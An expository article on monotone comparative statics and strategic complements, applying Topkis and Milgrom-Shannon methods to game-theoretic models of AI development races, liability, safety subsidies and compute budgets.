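# Monotone comparative statics and strategic complements in models of AI races

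## The policy question and the terms needed to ask it

Monotone comparative statics is a set of methods in mathematical economics for determining whether a choice, or the outcome of a game among several players, goes up or down when circumstances change. Economists usually apply it to firms, consumers and markets, but it also bears on a question about artificial intelligence. Suppose three companies are racing to build the most capable AI system, and one of them binds itself to go slower. Do the other two slow down as well, or speed up?

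The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. Anthropic took one step alone, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but Amodei left limits on speed to coordination among companies and governments. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) describe two intuitions about what rivals would do. One is that if a firm slows down, a rival will press ahead. The other is that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome can restrain each other.

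Anthropic then slowed down alone, at least a little. At the end of November it put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei called the delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the essay that announced it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said more bluntly that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If that is right, restraint by Anthropic should slow the others. The opposite fear has a weaker version, in which rivals keep their old pace, and a stronger one, in which they speed up.

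### A race model in outline

Most formal models of the race share a few parts. There are $N$ developers, and developer $i$ chooses a speed $x_i$, meaning the effort or share of resources that it puts into advancing capability. One developer wins a prize worth $\Pi$, and $p_i$ is developer $i$'s chance of being that one. Every developer also has a business worth $B$ that it keeps whether it wins or loses. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and the businesses together, and $S$ is the probability that none occurs. Speed may also have a direct cost $c(x_i)$. Developer $i$'s payoff is then

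$$U_i = S(x_1,\dots,x_N)\,\big[B + \Pi\, p_i(x_1,\dots,x_N)\big] - c(x_i).$$

Going faster raises $p_i$, lowers $S$ and adds to the cost. Everyone shares the risk of catastrophe, $1-S$, so a developer that speeds up endangers its rivals' property as well as its own.

Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies this outline to three companies, each of which chooses the share of its computing power that goes to capability research. Gan replaces the direct cost with impatience, a discount of 0.25 percent a month, which gives each company a reason to hurry even without a contest. In other models, firms choose a different action. In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described in 2016, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each firm takes its capability as given and chooses how much safety to keep. Cutting safety raises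 its chance of winning and encourages its competitors to cut theirs. Less safety in that model corresponds to more speed in the outline above.

A contest success function converts developers' speeds into their chances of winning. The simplest one divides a developer's speed by the total, $p_i = x_i/(x_1+\dots+x_N)$, so a developer twice as fast as a rival is twice as likely to win. Gan uses the logit form, in which each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by the same factor. With Gan's numbers, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a company one year ahead of two level rivals wins with probability 55 percent, compared with one third if all three are level. Gan chose the factor so that the companies in the model would put half of their computing power into research, rather than estimating it from market data. Only the gaps between arrival dates matter in the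 logit form, so the odds stay the same if every company arrives a month earlier. Under the ratio rule, the odds move closer to even if every developer adds the same amount of speed.

Modellers mostly represent the risk of catastrophe with a hazard rate, the rate at which an event occurs given that it has not occurred yet. Summing the monthly hazards gives a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-H}$. In Gan's example, twelve months at 1 percent each give $H = 0.12$, so the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent.

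A developer's best response is a speed that gives it the highest payoff, given its rivals' speeds. Several speeds may tie. A Nash equilibrium is a list of speeds, one for each developer, in which each speed is a best response to the others. Comparative statics is the study of how a choice or an equilibrium changes when a parameter changes. In the question about the three companies, the parameter is the speed the first has committed to, and the equilibrium is between the other two.

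### Strategic complements and strategic substitutes

Developers' speeds are strategic complements when one developer going faster raises a rival's marginal gain from going faster, which leads the rival to speed up. Suppose going fast costs developer A 2 and earns it 1 if developer B is slow but 3 if B is fast, perhaps because customers leave a developer that falls a generation behind. Then A goes fast only if B does.

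Speeds are strategic substitutes when an increase in one developer's speed lowers a rival's marginal gain from speed, so the rival chooses to go slower. For example, the cost of going fast might still be 2, while the benefit to A is 3 if B is slow but only 1 if B is fast, perhaps because a fast B will take most of the market anyway. A then goes fast only if B is slow.

The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" come from work on oligopoly by Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer, who studied how a firm's actions in one market change its own costs in another, and so change how its competitors behave there. Both terms describe marginal gains rather than total profits. A fast B may hurt A's profits in both examples, but it makes extra speed worth more to A if their speeds are complements and less if they are substitutes. When one company slows down, its rivals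 therefore slow down too under complements, while under substitutes they speed up and offset part of the slowdown.

In Gan's model, when all $N$ companies are going at nearly the same speed, a small restraint by one makes the others slow down if the ratio of the prize to the business, $\Pi/B$, is above $N(N-2)$, and speed up if it is below. For three companies the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio in Gan's baseline, so a small restraint there draws no response. But when one company makes a large cut, from spending 50 percent of its computing power on research to 0.06 percent, the other two come down from 50 to 35 percent. So even with the model's parameters fixed, companies that don't respond to a small restraint may still respond to a large one.

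### How a choice of formula can decide the answer

People could at least use evidence to argue about the size of the prize. The problem is worse when the direction of an effect depends on the shape of a curve that the modeller chose because it was easy to work with.

The problem arises even in a small example without any contest. Three developers each choose a speed between 0 and 1. Each gets $x_i - x_i^2/2$ from its own speed and loses 3.24 if there is a catastrophe, whose probability $D(X)$ depends on the total speed $X$. Let $D(X) = 0.077X^2$, so each further unit of speed adds more danger than the one before. In equilibrium, all three choose a speed of about 0.40. If the first developer commits to stopping entirely, the other two increase their speeds to 0.50.

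Suppose danger is instead $D(X) = 1 - e^{-X/4}$, which is what a cumulative hazard proportional to total speed would give. This curve also rises with speed, and it has the same slope as the previous curve at the starting point. Each developer's equilibrium speed is again about 0.40, but when the first developer stops, the other two slow to 0.30.

A developer in this example weighs its private gain from going slightly faster against the danger this adds. Under the first formula, the added danger shrinks when another developer stops, so the remaining developer has more reason to speed up. Under the second, the added danger grows, because the world is more likely to survive the other developers and so more likely to be there for this one to destroy. In both formulas faster development is more dangerous, which is about all that most people would claim to know. Someone who chose between them for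 ease of algebra would therefore settle the policy question unintentionally.

Varying the numbers in a formula does not guard against this. In the first version, replacing 0.077 with another positive number changes how much the rivals speed up but never makes them slow down.

### Two methods for finding a direction

The older method works with derivatives. If $x$ is a developer's speed and $t$ is a parameter, such as a tax or a rival's speed, then at an interior best choice the slope of the payoff is zero: $\partial U/\partial x = 0$. This is the first-order condition. Differentiating it with respect to $t$ gives

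$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 U/\partial x\,\partial t}{\partial^2 U/\partial x^2}.$$

At a proper peak the denominator is negative, so the response has the same sign as the numerator, which is the effect of $t$ on the marginal gain from speed. The formula also has the advantage of giving the size of the response.

Differentiating the first-order condition requires three assumptions. The first is that the payoff is smooth, so that it can be differentiated. The second is that the payoff is concave, meaning that its slope keeps falling as speed rises. Otherwise, a point of zero slope may not be the best choice. In a version of Gan's model where the final stretch of development takes nine months instead of eighteen, the first-order condition can hold at a research share of 50 percent, but that point is a minimum of the payoff. A company facing rivals at 50 percent would do better by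 slowing almost to zero or by going to the highest share allowed. Gan therefore checked the reported equilibria by searching numerically over each company's alternatives, but says that these checks do not prove that the equilibria are unique. Uniqueness is the third assumption. If there are several equilibria, the derivative describes how one of them shifts, but not what happens if the companies move from one to another.

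The other method, which goes back to Donald Topkis's 1978 work, compares actions two at a time instead of using derivatives. Suppose that whenever a higher speed is better than a lower one at some value of the parameter, it is also better at every larger value. Then raising the parameter cannot give the developer a reason to slow down. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, turned this reasoning into a necessary and sufficient condition for the set of best choices to move in one direction. Neither the shape of the payoff between the two speeds nor the number of peaks matters.

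Such a comparison works just as well when the choices are discrete. In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each participant chose in every round between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. We can't take a derivative with respect to a choice between two options, but we can still ask whether a rule change that makes Unsafe attractive could make it unattractive again if taken further. Real developers also face discrete choices, such as whether to start a large training run this month or next.

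The order method also works with multiple equilibria, at least when speeds are complements. It gives the direction in which the highest and lowest equilibria move, however many lie between them. The method does not give magnitudes. If the ranking of two speeds flips back and forth as the parameter rises, it does not give a direction either, and the modeller has to return to particular formulas or find a narrower, defensible assumption.

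### Robust signs

A robust sign is a direction of effect that holds for every function in a stated class, not only for the one used in the model. In the example with the two danger formulas, a rival's response to one developer's restraint has no robust sign over the class of all curves $D$ that rise with total speed, because the two formulas gave opposite answers. The sign is robust over the narrower class of curves that rise ever more steeply. For these curves, if one developer slows and the other is held to its old speed, the remaining developer never gains a reason to slow down. For curves that rise but flatten out, it never gains a reason to speed up. Both results hold for any form of private gain the developer gets from its own speed, so the quadratic term in the example only served to produce numbers.

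Two people who dispute whether restraint slows rivals can more usefully ask whether the danger from an extra unit of speed grows or shrinks as others go faster. They may not be able to settle that either, but the question is empirical, and an answer would apply to every model in the class. Widening the class makes the claim stronger and harder to prove. A result about the direction of the effect is still useful if it holds only for logit contests with a prize worth more than three times the business, provided that its limits are stated.

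Analyzing a policy's effect on risk takes four stages. The first is the change in one developer's best choice while its rivals' speeds stay fixed. The second is the rivals' best responses to that change. Those responses alter everyone's incentives again, so the third stage is the new equilibrium, in which each developer's speed is a best response to the others' speeds. The fourth is the change in risk, which depends on all the speeds and can move differently from any one of them. In the example with the first danger formula, the two rivals each sped up from 0.40 to 0.50, but total speed fell from 1.2 to 1.0.

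## When one developer's choice moves in a known direction

Suppose a government makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. A developer that chooses speed $x$ then gets $b(x) - L\,h(x)$, where $b(x)$ is its private gain from that speed, $h(x)$ is the harm it expects to cause, and $L$ is what it must pay per unit of harm. A higher $L$ ought to slow the developer down. We can hold its rivals' speeds fixed when we ask whether this is true for every plausible $b$ and $h$, because the question is only about one developer's choice.

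More generally, let $f(x,t)$ be the developer's payoff from action $x$ when a parameter equals $t$, and let the menu $S$ be the set of actions it can choose from. We want to know when the best actions in $S$ move up as $t$ rises. We have to define "up" because an action may have several parts and several actions may tie for best.

### Ordering actions and sets of actions

A developer might choose how much computing power and how many staff to put into capability research. One plan is higher than another if it has at least as much of both and more of one. This ranking is a partial order, which means that it is transitive, every plan ranks at least as high as itself, and two different plans cannot each rank at least as high as the other. It is only partial because a plan with more computing power but fewer staff than another is neither higher nor lower.

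The meet of two plans has the smaller amount of each input, and the join has the larger. In this table, the first number is computing power and the second is staff.

| Plan A | Plan B | Meet | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |

A set of plans is a lattice if it contains the meet and the join of every pair of its members. The four plans in the table form a lattice, but they would not without (2, 3), which is the join of (1, 3) and (2, 1). Separate limits on each ingredient always leave a lattice, but a fixed budget shared between them generally does not, which causes difficulties when a developer chooses capability and safety together. Any set of speeds is a lattice because speeds are single numbers.

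Economists use the strong set order to compare sets of tied actions. A set $Z$ is higher than a set $Y$ if, for every $y$ in $Y$ and $z$ in $Z$, the smaller of the two (or their meet) is in $Y$ and the larger (or their join) is in $Z$.

| Best speeds before | Best speeds after | Higher? |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | {2, 3} | Yes |
| {1, 2} | {1, 2} | Yes, weakly |
| {1, 3} | {2, 4} | No |

In the last row, the lowest and highest best speeds both rise, but a developer could still drop from 3 to 2, even though 2 was not one of its best speeds before the change. The strong set order allows a drop only between two speeds that tie for best both before and after the change.

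### Increasing differences and supermodularity

A payoff has increasing differences if the gain from a higher action never shrinks as the parameter rises. For every $x''>x'$ and $t''>t'$,

$$f(x'',t'')-f(x',t'')\;\ge\; f(x'',t')-f(x',t').$$

Suppose a developer has a 20 percent chance of winning a prize if it is slow, 40 percent at a medium speed and 50 percent if it is fast. The three speeds cost 0, 3 and 6.

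| Prize | Slow | Medium | Fast | Gain, slow to medium | Gain, medium to fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 40 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 5 | 1 |

As the prize rises, both gains rise, and the developer's best speed goes from slow to medium to fast. Different costs would change the prize at which the developer switches but never the direction of the switch, because the costs don't depend on the prize. Topkis proved in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* (1978) that increasing differences are enough for the set of best speeds to rise in the strong set order. This holds even if the payoff has jumps or the best speed is the slowest or fastest available.

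When a developer's plan has two parts, increasing differences are not enough to ensure that its choice moves in a known direction. *Another characterization of quasisupermodularity* (Kukushkin, 2009) gives a counterexample with four options, which we can read as a developer deciding whether to expand its computing power, its staff, both or neither.

| | Neither | Computing power | Staff | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
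| Low $t$ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| High $t$ | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Raising $t$ adds 3 to the value of expanding computing power, 1 to the value of expanding staff and 4 to the value of expanding both, so every expansion becomes more attractive. But the developer switches from expanding staff to expanding computing power, so it ends up with more computing power and less staff. This happens because each expansion makes the other less attractive. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, describes a similar case with two managers who each control one decision and respond to the other's latest choice. When the parameter rises, both expand, then each cuts back because the other has expanded, then both expand again. We can't tell from this sequence whether either manager's choice ends up higher or lower.

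Supermodularity rules this out. A payoff is supermodular in the developer's own actions if, for any two plans $x$ and $y$, with meet $x\wedge y$ and join $x\vee y$,

$$f(x\wedge y,t)+f(x\vee y,t)\;\ge\; f(x,t)+f(y,t).$$

In Kukushkin's example, the left side at low $t$ is $0+0$ and the right side is $3+4$. For smooth payoffs, supermodularity means that the cross-partial derivative between any two of the developer's own actions is never negative. Topkis's general theorem is that the best plans rise with $t$ if the payoff is supermodular in $x$ and has increasing differences in $x$ and $t$. If there are several parameters, they don't have to reinforce one another, because the developer doesn't choose them.

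### Conditions that depend only on rankings

Whether payoffs have increasing differences depends on the scale used to measure them. In the next table, the gain from going fast triples when $t$ rises, but it stays the same if we first take square roots of the payoffs and falls if we take logarithms.

| | Slow | Fast | Gain | Gain in square roots | Gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low $t$ | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.39 |
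| High $t$ | 16 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 0.45 |

Fast is better than slow in every version. A strictly increasing transformation of the payoffs preserves which of two speeds is better, so it cannot change the developer's choice. Increasing differences is therefore a stricter condition than the conclusion requires. A modeller also need not know whether a developer cares about dollars or their logarithm.

Milgrom and Shannon therefore used conditions that depend only on how a developer ranks its options. A payoff satisfies single crossing if, for every $x''>x'$ and $t''>t'$,

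$$f(x'',t')\ge f(x',t')\;\Rightarrow\; f(x'',t'')\ge f(x',t''),$$

and if the same holds with strict inequalities. Plotted against $t$, the gain from the higher speed goes from negative to positive at most once and never goes back. The table above satisfies single crossing in all three units. Increasing differences imply single crossing, but single crossing does not imply increasing differences, as the logarithms show. As Sarver explains, the transformation can even differ from one value of the parameter to the next. Dividing the payoff by a positive $t$ leaves the best speed unchanged, for example, whereas dividing it by $x$ could change it.

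Quasisupermodularity is the ordinal version of supermodularity. It requires that if $x$ is at least as good as $x\wedge y$, then $x\vee y$ is at least as good as $y$, and that the same holds with "strictly better than" in place of "at least as good as". For example, if expanding staff is worthwhile on its own, it must also be worthwhile alongside more computing power.

| Neither | Computing power | Staff | Both | Supermodular? | Quasisupermodular? |
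|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | No | No |

In the first row, each expansion adds 5 on its own and only 2 if the other is also made, but it is still worth making. The second row is Kukushkin's example at low $t$, where expanding staff adds 4 on its own but subtracts 3 if computing power also expands.

Milgrom and Shannon proved that the developer's best actions rise whenever $t$ rises or the menu moves up in the strong set order, if and only if the payoff is quasisupermodular in the developer's own actions and satisfies single crossing in $x$ and $t$. When the developer chooses only a speed, quasisupermodularity always holds, because the meet and join of two speeds are the slower and the faster of the two.

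To prove this for a single speed, suppose that fast is among the best speeds at low $t$ and slow is among the best at high $t$, so the developer might slow down as $t$ rises. Fast is at least as good as slow at low $t$, so by single crossing it is at least as good at high $t$. Since slow is among the best speeds at high $t$, the two must tie there. They must also tie at low $t$, because if fast were strictly better at low $t$, it would be strictly better at high $t$ too. The developer can therefore slow down only between speeds that tie at both values of $t$, which is the only kind of drop the strong set order permits.

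The sum of two payoffs that satisfy single crossing may not satisfy it, as Quah and Strulovici (2010) discuss in *Aggregating the single crossing property*. This becomes a problem when a developer has to average over what it doesn't know about its rivals.

### Why single crossing is a test of robustness

The "only if" half of the theorem matters for arguments about policy. Suppose single crossing fails because a developer prefers the faster of two speeds at low $t$ and the slower at high $t$. If the menu contains only those two speeds, raising $t$ makes the developer slow down. Kukushkin shows that checking every menu of two speeds is equivalent to checking every menu of speeds.

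| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff at low $t$ | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Payoff at high $t$ | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

With all four speeds available, the best speed rises from 2 to 3 as $t$ increases. But if the developer can choose only 1 or 4, perhaps because it must either start a large training run or skip it, it picks 4 at low $t$ and 1 at high $t$.

A modeller who is sure that the developer can choose any of the four speeds doesn't need single crossing here. But outsiders rarely know which speeds a company can choose, and a new regulation or chip shortage may remove some of them. Single crossing is the weakest assumption that guarantees a higher $t$ never slows the developer, whichever speeds are available.

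If we are unsure about part of the payoff as well, we need increasing differences. Suppose the gain from going fast rather than slow falls from 6 to 4 as $t$ rises. Fast is better at both values, so single crossing holds. Now add an overlooked cost of speed that lowers this gain by 5. The gain now falls from 1 to −1 as $t$ rises, so the developer switches from fast to slow. Only increasing differences rule out such a reversal for every cost or benefit that depends on speed alone.

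Some of a developer's options have no natural order. For example, publishing a model, selling access to it and keeping it in-house aren't points on a scale of speed. In *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019) drop the assumption that the order is known in advance. They require only that the difference in payoff between any two options changes sign at most once, in either direction, as the parameter rises.

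| Lead over rivals | Publish | Sell access | Keep in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 months | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 months | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Each pair of columns changes rank once, which gives the order publish, sell access, keep in-house. A longer lead moves the developer along this order even if we remove an option. Kartik and colleagues prove that, apart from some details about ties, their condition holds exactly when, for every menu, the parameter values at which an agent picks a given option form an unbroken range. If a developer strictly preferred publishing to selling access with no lead and with a long lead, but not with a medium one, no ordering of the options would make its choices monotone.

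But most real options are gambles, and the condition is hard to satisfy when it must hold for every gamble over outcomes. Every developer's utility must then be equivalent to a weighted average of the utilities at the two extremes of the parameter, with more weight on the upper extreme as the parameter rises. Among utilities that fall with some power of the distance from an ideal outcome, only squared distance meets this requirement. Kartik and colleagues have since applied the idea beyond expected utility. The framework in *Convex Choice* (2024) covers, for example, rank-dependent utility, in which the weight on an outcome also depends on its rank.

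### How long to continue a pause

If the menu is an unbroken range, such as every speed from 1 to 4, a weaker condition than single crossing is enough. Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, propose one. Single crossing restricts every pair of a higher action $x''$ and a lower action $x'$, but the interval dominance order restricts a pair only if, at low $t$, $x''$ is at least as good as every action from $x'$ up to $x''$. In that case $x''$ must still be at least as good as $x'$ at high $t$, and strictly better if it was strictly better at low $t$. In the four-speed table, speed 4 beats speed 1 at low $t$, but 2 and 3 both beat 4, so interval dominance doesn't restrict how 1 and 4 compare at high $t$. Interval dominance ensures that the best choice rises on every unbroken range, and under a mild regularity condition, this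 result also requires it.

Interval dominance can be used to find the best time to stop something. Suppose a developer has paused training and must decide how many periods to continue the pause. The first period is worth 3, because engineers fix flaws that are easy to find. The second is worth −4, because customers leave and the safety research has produced nothing yet. The third is worth 6, because the research produces results. The developer weights each period at a fixed fraction of the period before it, and a more patient developer uses a larger fraction.

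| Length of pause | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at a fraction of 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Value at a fraction of 0.9 | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 4.3 |

The impatient developer pauses for one period and the patient one for three. Single crossing fails because the impatient developer prefers a two-period pause to no pause, while the patient one prefers no pause. If a regulator allowed only two-period pauses, the impatient developer would pause and the patient one would not.

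If a developer can end its pause at any time, becoming more patient never leads it to pause for less time. Quah and Strulovici write the value of stopping at time $x$ as $V_\delta(x)=\int_0^x e^{-\delta s}u(s)\,ds$, where $\delta$ is the discount rate and $u(s)$ is the gain or loss at time $s$. They prove that a lower $\delta$ never makes the best stopping time earlier, whatever the pattern of gains and losses. The first-order condition is little help here, because $V_\delta$ has a local peak wherever $u$ turns from positive to negative. Changing the discount rate doesn't move these peaks and affects only which one is highest.

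Suppose that $x''$ is the best stopping time in the interval from $x'$ to $x''$. Then at any moment in that interval, continuing to $x''$ is worth at least as much as stopping immediately. Greater patience multiplies the value at each time $s$ by a factor that grows with $s$, so later times gain the most weight and continuing from $x'$ to $x''$ remains worthwhile. The conclusion also holds if we subtract any cost that increases with the length of the pause, but it may fail if the cost decreases with length.

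### Comparing two regimes

Policymakers often compare only two situations, such as a penalty and no penalty. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, show that neither payoff then needs to be quasisupermodular, as long as some quasisupermodular payoff lies between them in the single-crossing sense. This means that if a higher plan beats a lower one under the lower regime, it also does so under the middle payoff, and if it does so under the middle payoff, it also does so under the higher regime. The middle payoff may be one of the two being compared. The result helps only with plans that have several parts, because quasisupermodularity holds automatically when the developer chooses only a speed.

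The leading case compares a tax with a subsidy, with no policy as the intermediate case. If the payoff without a policy is quasisupermodular, and the taxed or subsidised quantity rises with each action, the developer does more of everything under the subsidy than under the tax. The quantity can otherwise depend on the combination of actions in any way. In an AI race, for example, the tax could be a penalty that falls mostly on developers that expand both computing power and staff.

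| | Neither | Computing power | Staff | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Light penalty | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Heavier penalty | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Without a penalty, the developer expands both its computing power and its staff, and either penalty makes it give up one of these expansions. Amir and Rietzke's theorem covers the comparison of each penalty with no penalty, although neither penalised payoff is quasisupermodular. It does not cover the change from the light penalty to the heavier one, which makes the developer drop its extra computing power and expand its staff instead. So we can conclude that penalising large projects shrinks them, but not that a larger penalty shrinks every part of them further.

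The theorem can also compare the choices of two decision makers, such as a developer and a planner whose payoff is the developer's minus the harm to outsiders. If that harm rises with both computing power and staff, and the developer's payoff is quasisupermodular, the planner chooses no more of either than the developer does, however computing power and staff interact to produce harm.

### A developer liable for harm

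When a liable developer moves from speed $x'$ to a higher speed $x''$, its payoff changes by

$$b(x'')-b(x')-L\,[h(x'')-h(x')].$$

If harm increases with speed, this change falls as $L$ rises. The payoff then has increasing differences in speed and $-L$, so by Topkis's theorem a higher liability never raises the best speed. This holds for every $b$, including one that jumps when a developer becomes the leader. For problems that weigh a benefit against a cost in this way, *Comparing Optima* (Milgrom 1994) shows that, for many kinds of simplifying assumption about the benefit, a direction derived under the assumption also holds for general benefit functions.

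The argument needs $h$ to be increasing if it is to hold for every $b$. Suppose expected harm is 5 at medium speed and 4 at fast, perhaps because a fast developer finishes before dangerous techniques spread, and private gain is 1.5 higher at medium. With $L=1$, going fast saves the developer 1 in payments but gives up 1.5 in private gain, so it chooses medium. With $L=2$, going fast saves 2 in payments, so it chooses fast.

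We can drop that assumption if the private gain increases with speed. Dividing the payoff by $L$ gives $b(x)/L-h(x)$, which has the same best speed, so doubling the liability slows a developer exactly as much as halving its private gain would. If $b$ is increasing, the advantage of a faster speed in this rescaled payoff falls as $L$ rises, whatever the shape of $h$. Higher liability can therefore speed a developer up only if some faster speed brings both less private gain and less harm than a slower one. That is possible when $b$ is net of costs, since going faster may eventually cost more than it earns.

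Both results assume that the developer pays in full. Suppose instead that a court can take at most 8, the value of the developer's assets. Let harm be 1 if the developer goes slow and 4 if it goes fast, and let going fast bring 5 more in private gain.

| $L$ | Slow pays | Fast pays | Net gain from going fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Fast |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −1 | Slow |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | Fast |
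| 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | Fast |

Harm and private gain both increase with speed, but the effect of liability on speed no longer has a consistent sign. Raising $L$ from 1 to 2 slows the developer, and raising it further speeds it up again, because at higher rates even the slow developer loses much or all of what it owns. The net gain from going fast changes sign twice, so the developer's ranking of the two speeds switches and then switches back, and no transformation of the payoffs can change that. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would conclude that liability slows developers, and one who compared the middle two would conclude the opposite. The limit on payment is realistic for AI, because the harm from a catastrophe could easily exceed everything a developer owns.

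By contrast, raising the assets $W$ that the developer must keep within reach of claimants never speeds it up, provided that harm increases with speed and the cost of keeping the assets there doesn't depend on speed. The extra payment for going fast is $\min(Lh(x''),W)-\min(Lh(x'),W)$, which never falls as $W$ rises, so the result holds whatever the developer's private gain from racing. With $L=4$ in the example, raising $W$ from 8 to 16 increases the extra payment from 4 to 12, and the developer goes back to slow.

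## When one developer chooses capability and safety together

A liable developer can reduce the harm it expects to cause by spending more on safety instead of slowing down. If that spending makes going faster less dangerous, the developer may speed up. A policy that promotes safety could therefore also increase speed, even before any rival responds.

### How safety changes the gain from speed

Let $s$ be the developer's safety effort and $k(s)$ its cost. The cumulative hazard $h(x,s)$ depends on both speed and safety, and the developer keeps assets and prizes worth $b(x)$ if no catastrophe occurs. Its payoff is

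$$U(x,s)=e^{-h(x,s)}\,b(x)-k(s).$$

For a given level of safety, the cost $k(s)$ is the same at every speed, so it doesn't affect which speed is best. Taking logarithms of the rest preserves the ranking of speeds. Going from $x'$ to a higher speed $x''$ is therefore worthwhile if

$$\ln b(x'')-\ln b(x')\;\ge\; h(x'',s)-h(x',s).$$

Only the right side depends on safety. Speed and safety are complements if more safety lowers the hazard that extra speed adds, which for smooth functions means $\partial^2 h/\partial x\,\partial s\le 0$. If the hazard is the sum of a speed term and a safety term, safety has no effect on the best speed.

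Suppose the cumulative hazard is 0.2 if a developer goes slow and 0.6 if it goes fast. The last column of the table gives the percentage by which going fast must raise $b$ to be worthwhile.

| Effect of extra safety | Hazard if slow | Hazard if fast | Hazard added by speed | Required rise in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 49% |
| Halves the hazard | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 22% |
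| Removes 0.1 at either speed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 49% |
| Removes 0.1 only if slow | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 65% |

If going fast raises $b$ by 30 percent, the developer goes fast only when safety halves the hazard. If it raises $b$ by 55 percent, the developer goes fast unless safety stops working at high speed.

In Gan's racing model, safety knowledge multiplies the whole hazard by a factor that falls as knowledge accumulates. One year of safety research at the usual effort reduces the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Speed and safety are complements because this reduction also applies to the part of the hazard that comes from rapid progress. However, Gan fixes each company's safety effort during the race, so the model does not show how companies would respond to a safety subsidy.

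Speed can also make safety work less effective. Half of the safety learning in Gan's baseline takes time rather than dedicated compute, so a faster company reaches each capability level knowing less about safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about using AI systems for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. But going fast also triples the hazard in the table, which gives safety work more to remove. Speed and safety therefore remain complements unless high speed reduces the proportional effect of safety work by more than two thirds.

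Suppose a government pays the developer a fixed amount per unit of safety. Let $V(s)$ be the developer's payoff before the subsidy when it chooses the best speed for safety level $s$. The developer then maximizes $V(s)$ plus a subsidy proportional to $s$, so by Topkis's theorem a higher subsidy never reduces safety. If speed and safety are complements, it never reduces speed either. This holds for every $b$ and every cost of safety.

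For example, let $b$ be 1 if the developer goes slow and 1.3 if it goes fast, and suppose extra safety costs 0.2 and halves the hazard. Without a subsidy, the developer goes slow and skips the extra safety. If the government pays half the cost, the developer buys the extra safety and goes fast, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 18 to 26 percent.

A direct cost of speed strengthens the effect. If the developer must pay for a training run whether or not a catastrophe follows, it is more willing to pay when it is more likely to survive and collect the returns. More safety then encourages speed even if the hazard is additive.

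### When capability and safety share a compute budget

So far, the developer could add safety without giving up any speed. Suppose instead that it must divide a fixed amount of compute $K$ between speed $x$ and safety $s$, so that $x+s=K$. It can choose $(K,0)$, which puts all the compute into speed, or $(0,K)$, which puts it all into safety. The join of these plans is $(K,K)$, which requires twice the available compute, and their meet is $(0,0)$, which uses none. Neither satisfies $x+s=K$, so the set of possible plans is not a lattice.

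Allowing the developer to leave compute unused doesn't solve the problem. As Quah points out for consumers' budgets, a larger budget set is not higher than a smaller one in the strong set order. With budgets of 4 and 5, for instance, the join of $(4,0)$ and $(0,5)$ is $(4,5)$, which uses 9 units of compute. So we can't use the standard theorem to predict what a developer does with more compute.

More compute can reduce safety. Let the payoff be $x^2+3s$, where $x$ is speed and $s$ is safety, so that speed has increasing returns, perhaps because small training runs are of little use. With 2 units of compute, devoting them all to safety gives 6 and devoting them all to speed gives 4. With 4 units, the payoffs are 12 and 16. Splitting the compute is worse in both cases, so doubling it cuts safety from 2 to 0. This payoff is supermodular because neither activity affects the gain from the other.

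*The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* (Quah 2007) develops a weaker way of ordering constraint sets that ranks budgets by size. It requires a stronger condition on the payoff, which holds if the payoff is both supermodular and concave. A larger budget then lowers neither activity. If several plans tie for best, this means that for each best plan under the smaller budget, some best plan under the larger one has at least as much of both activities.

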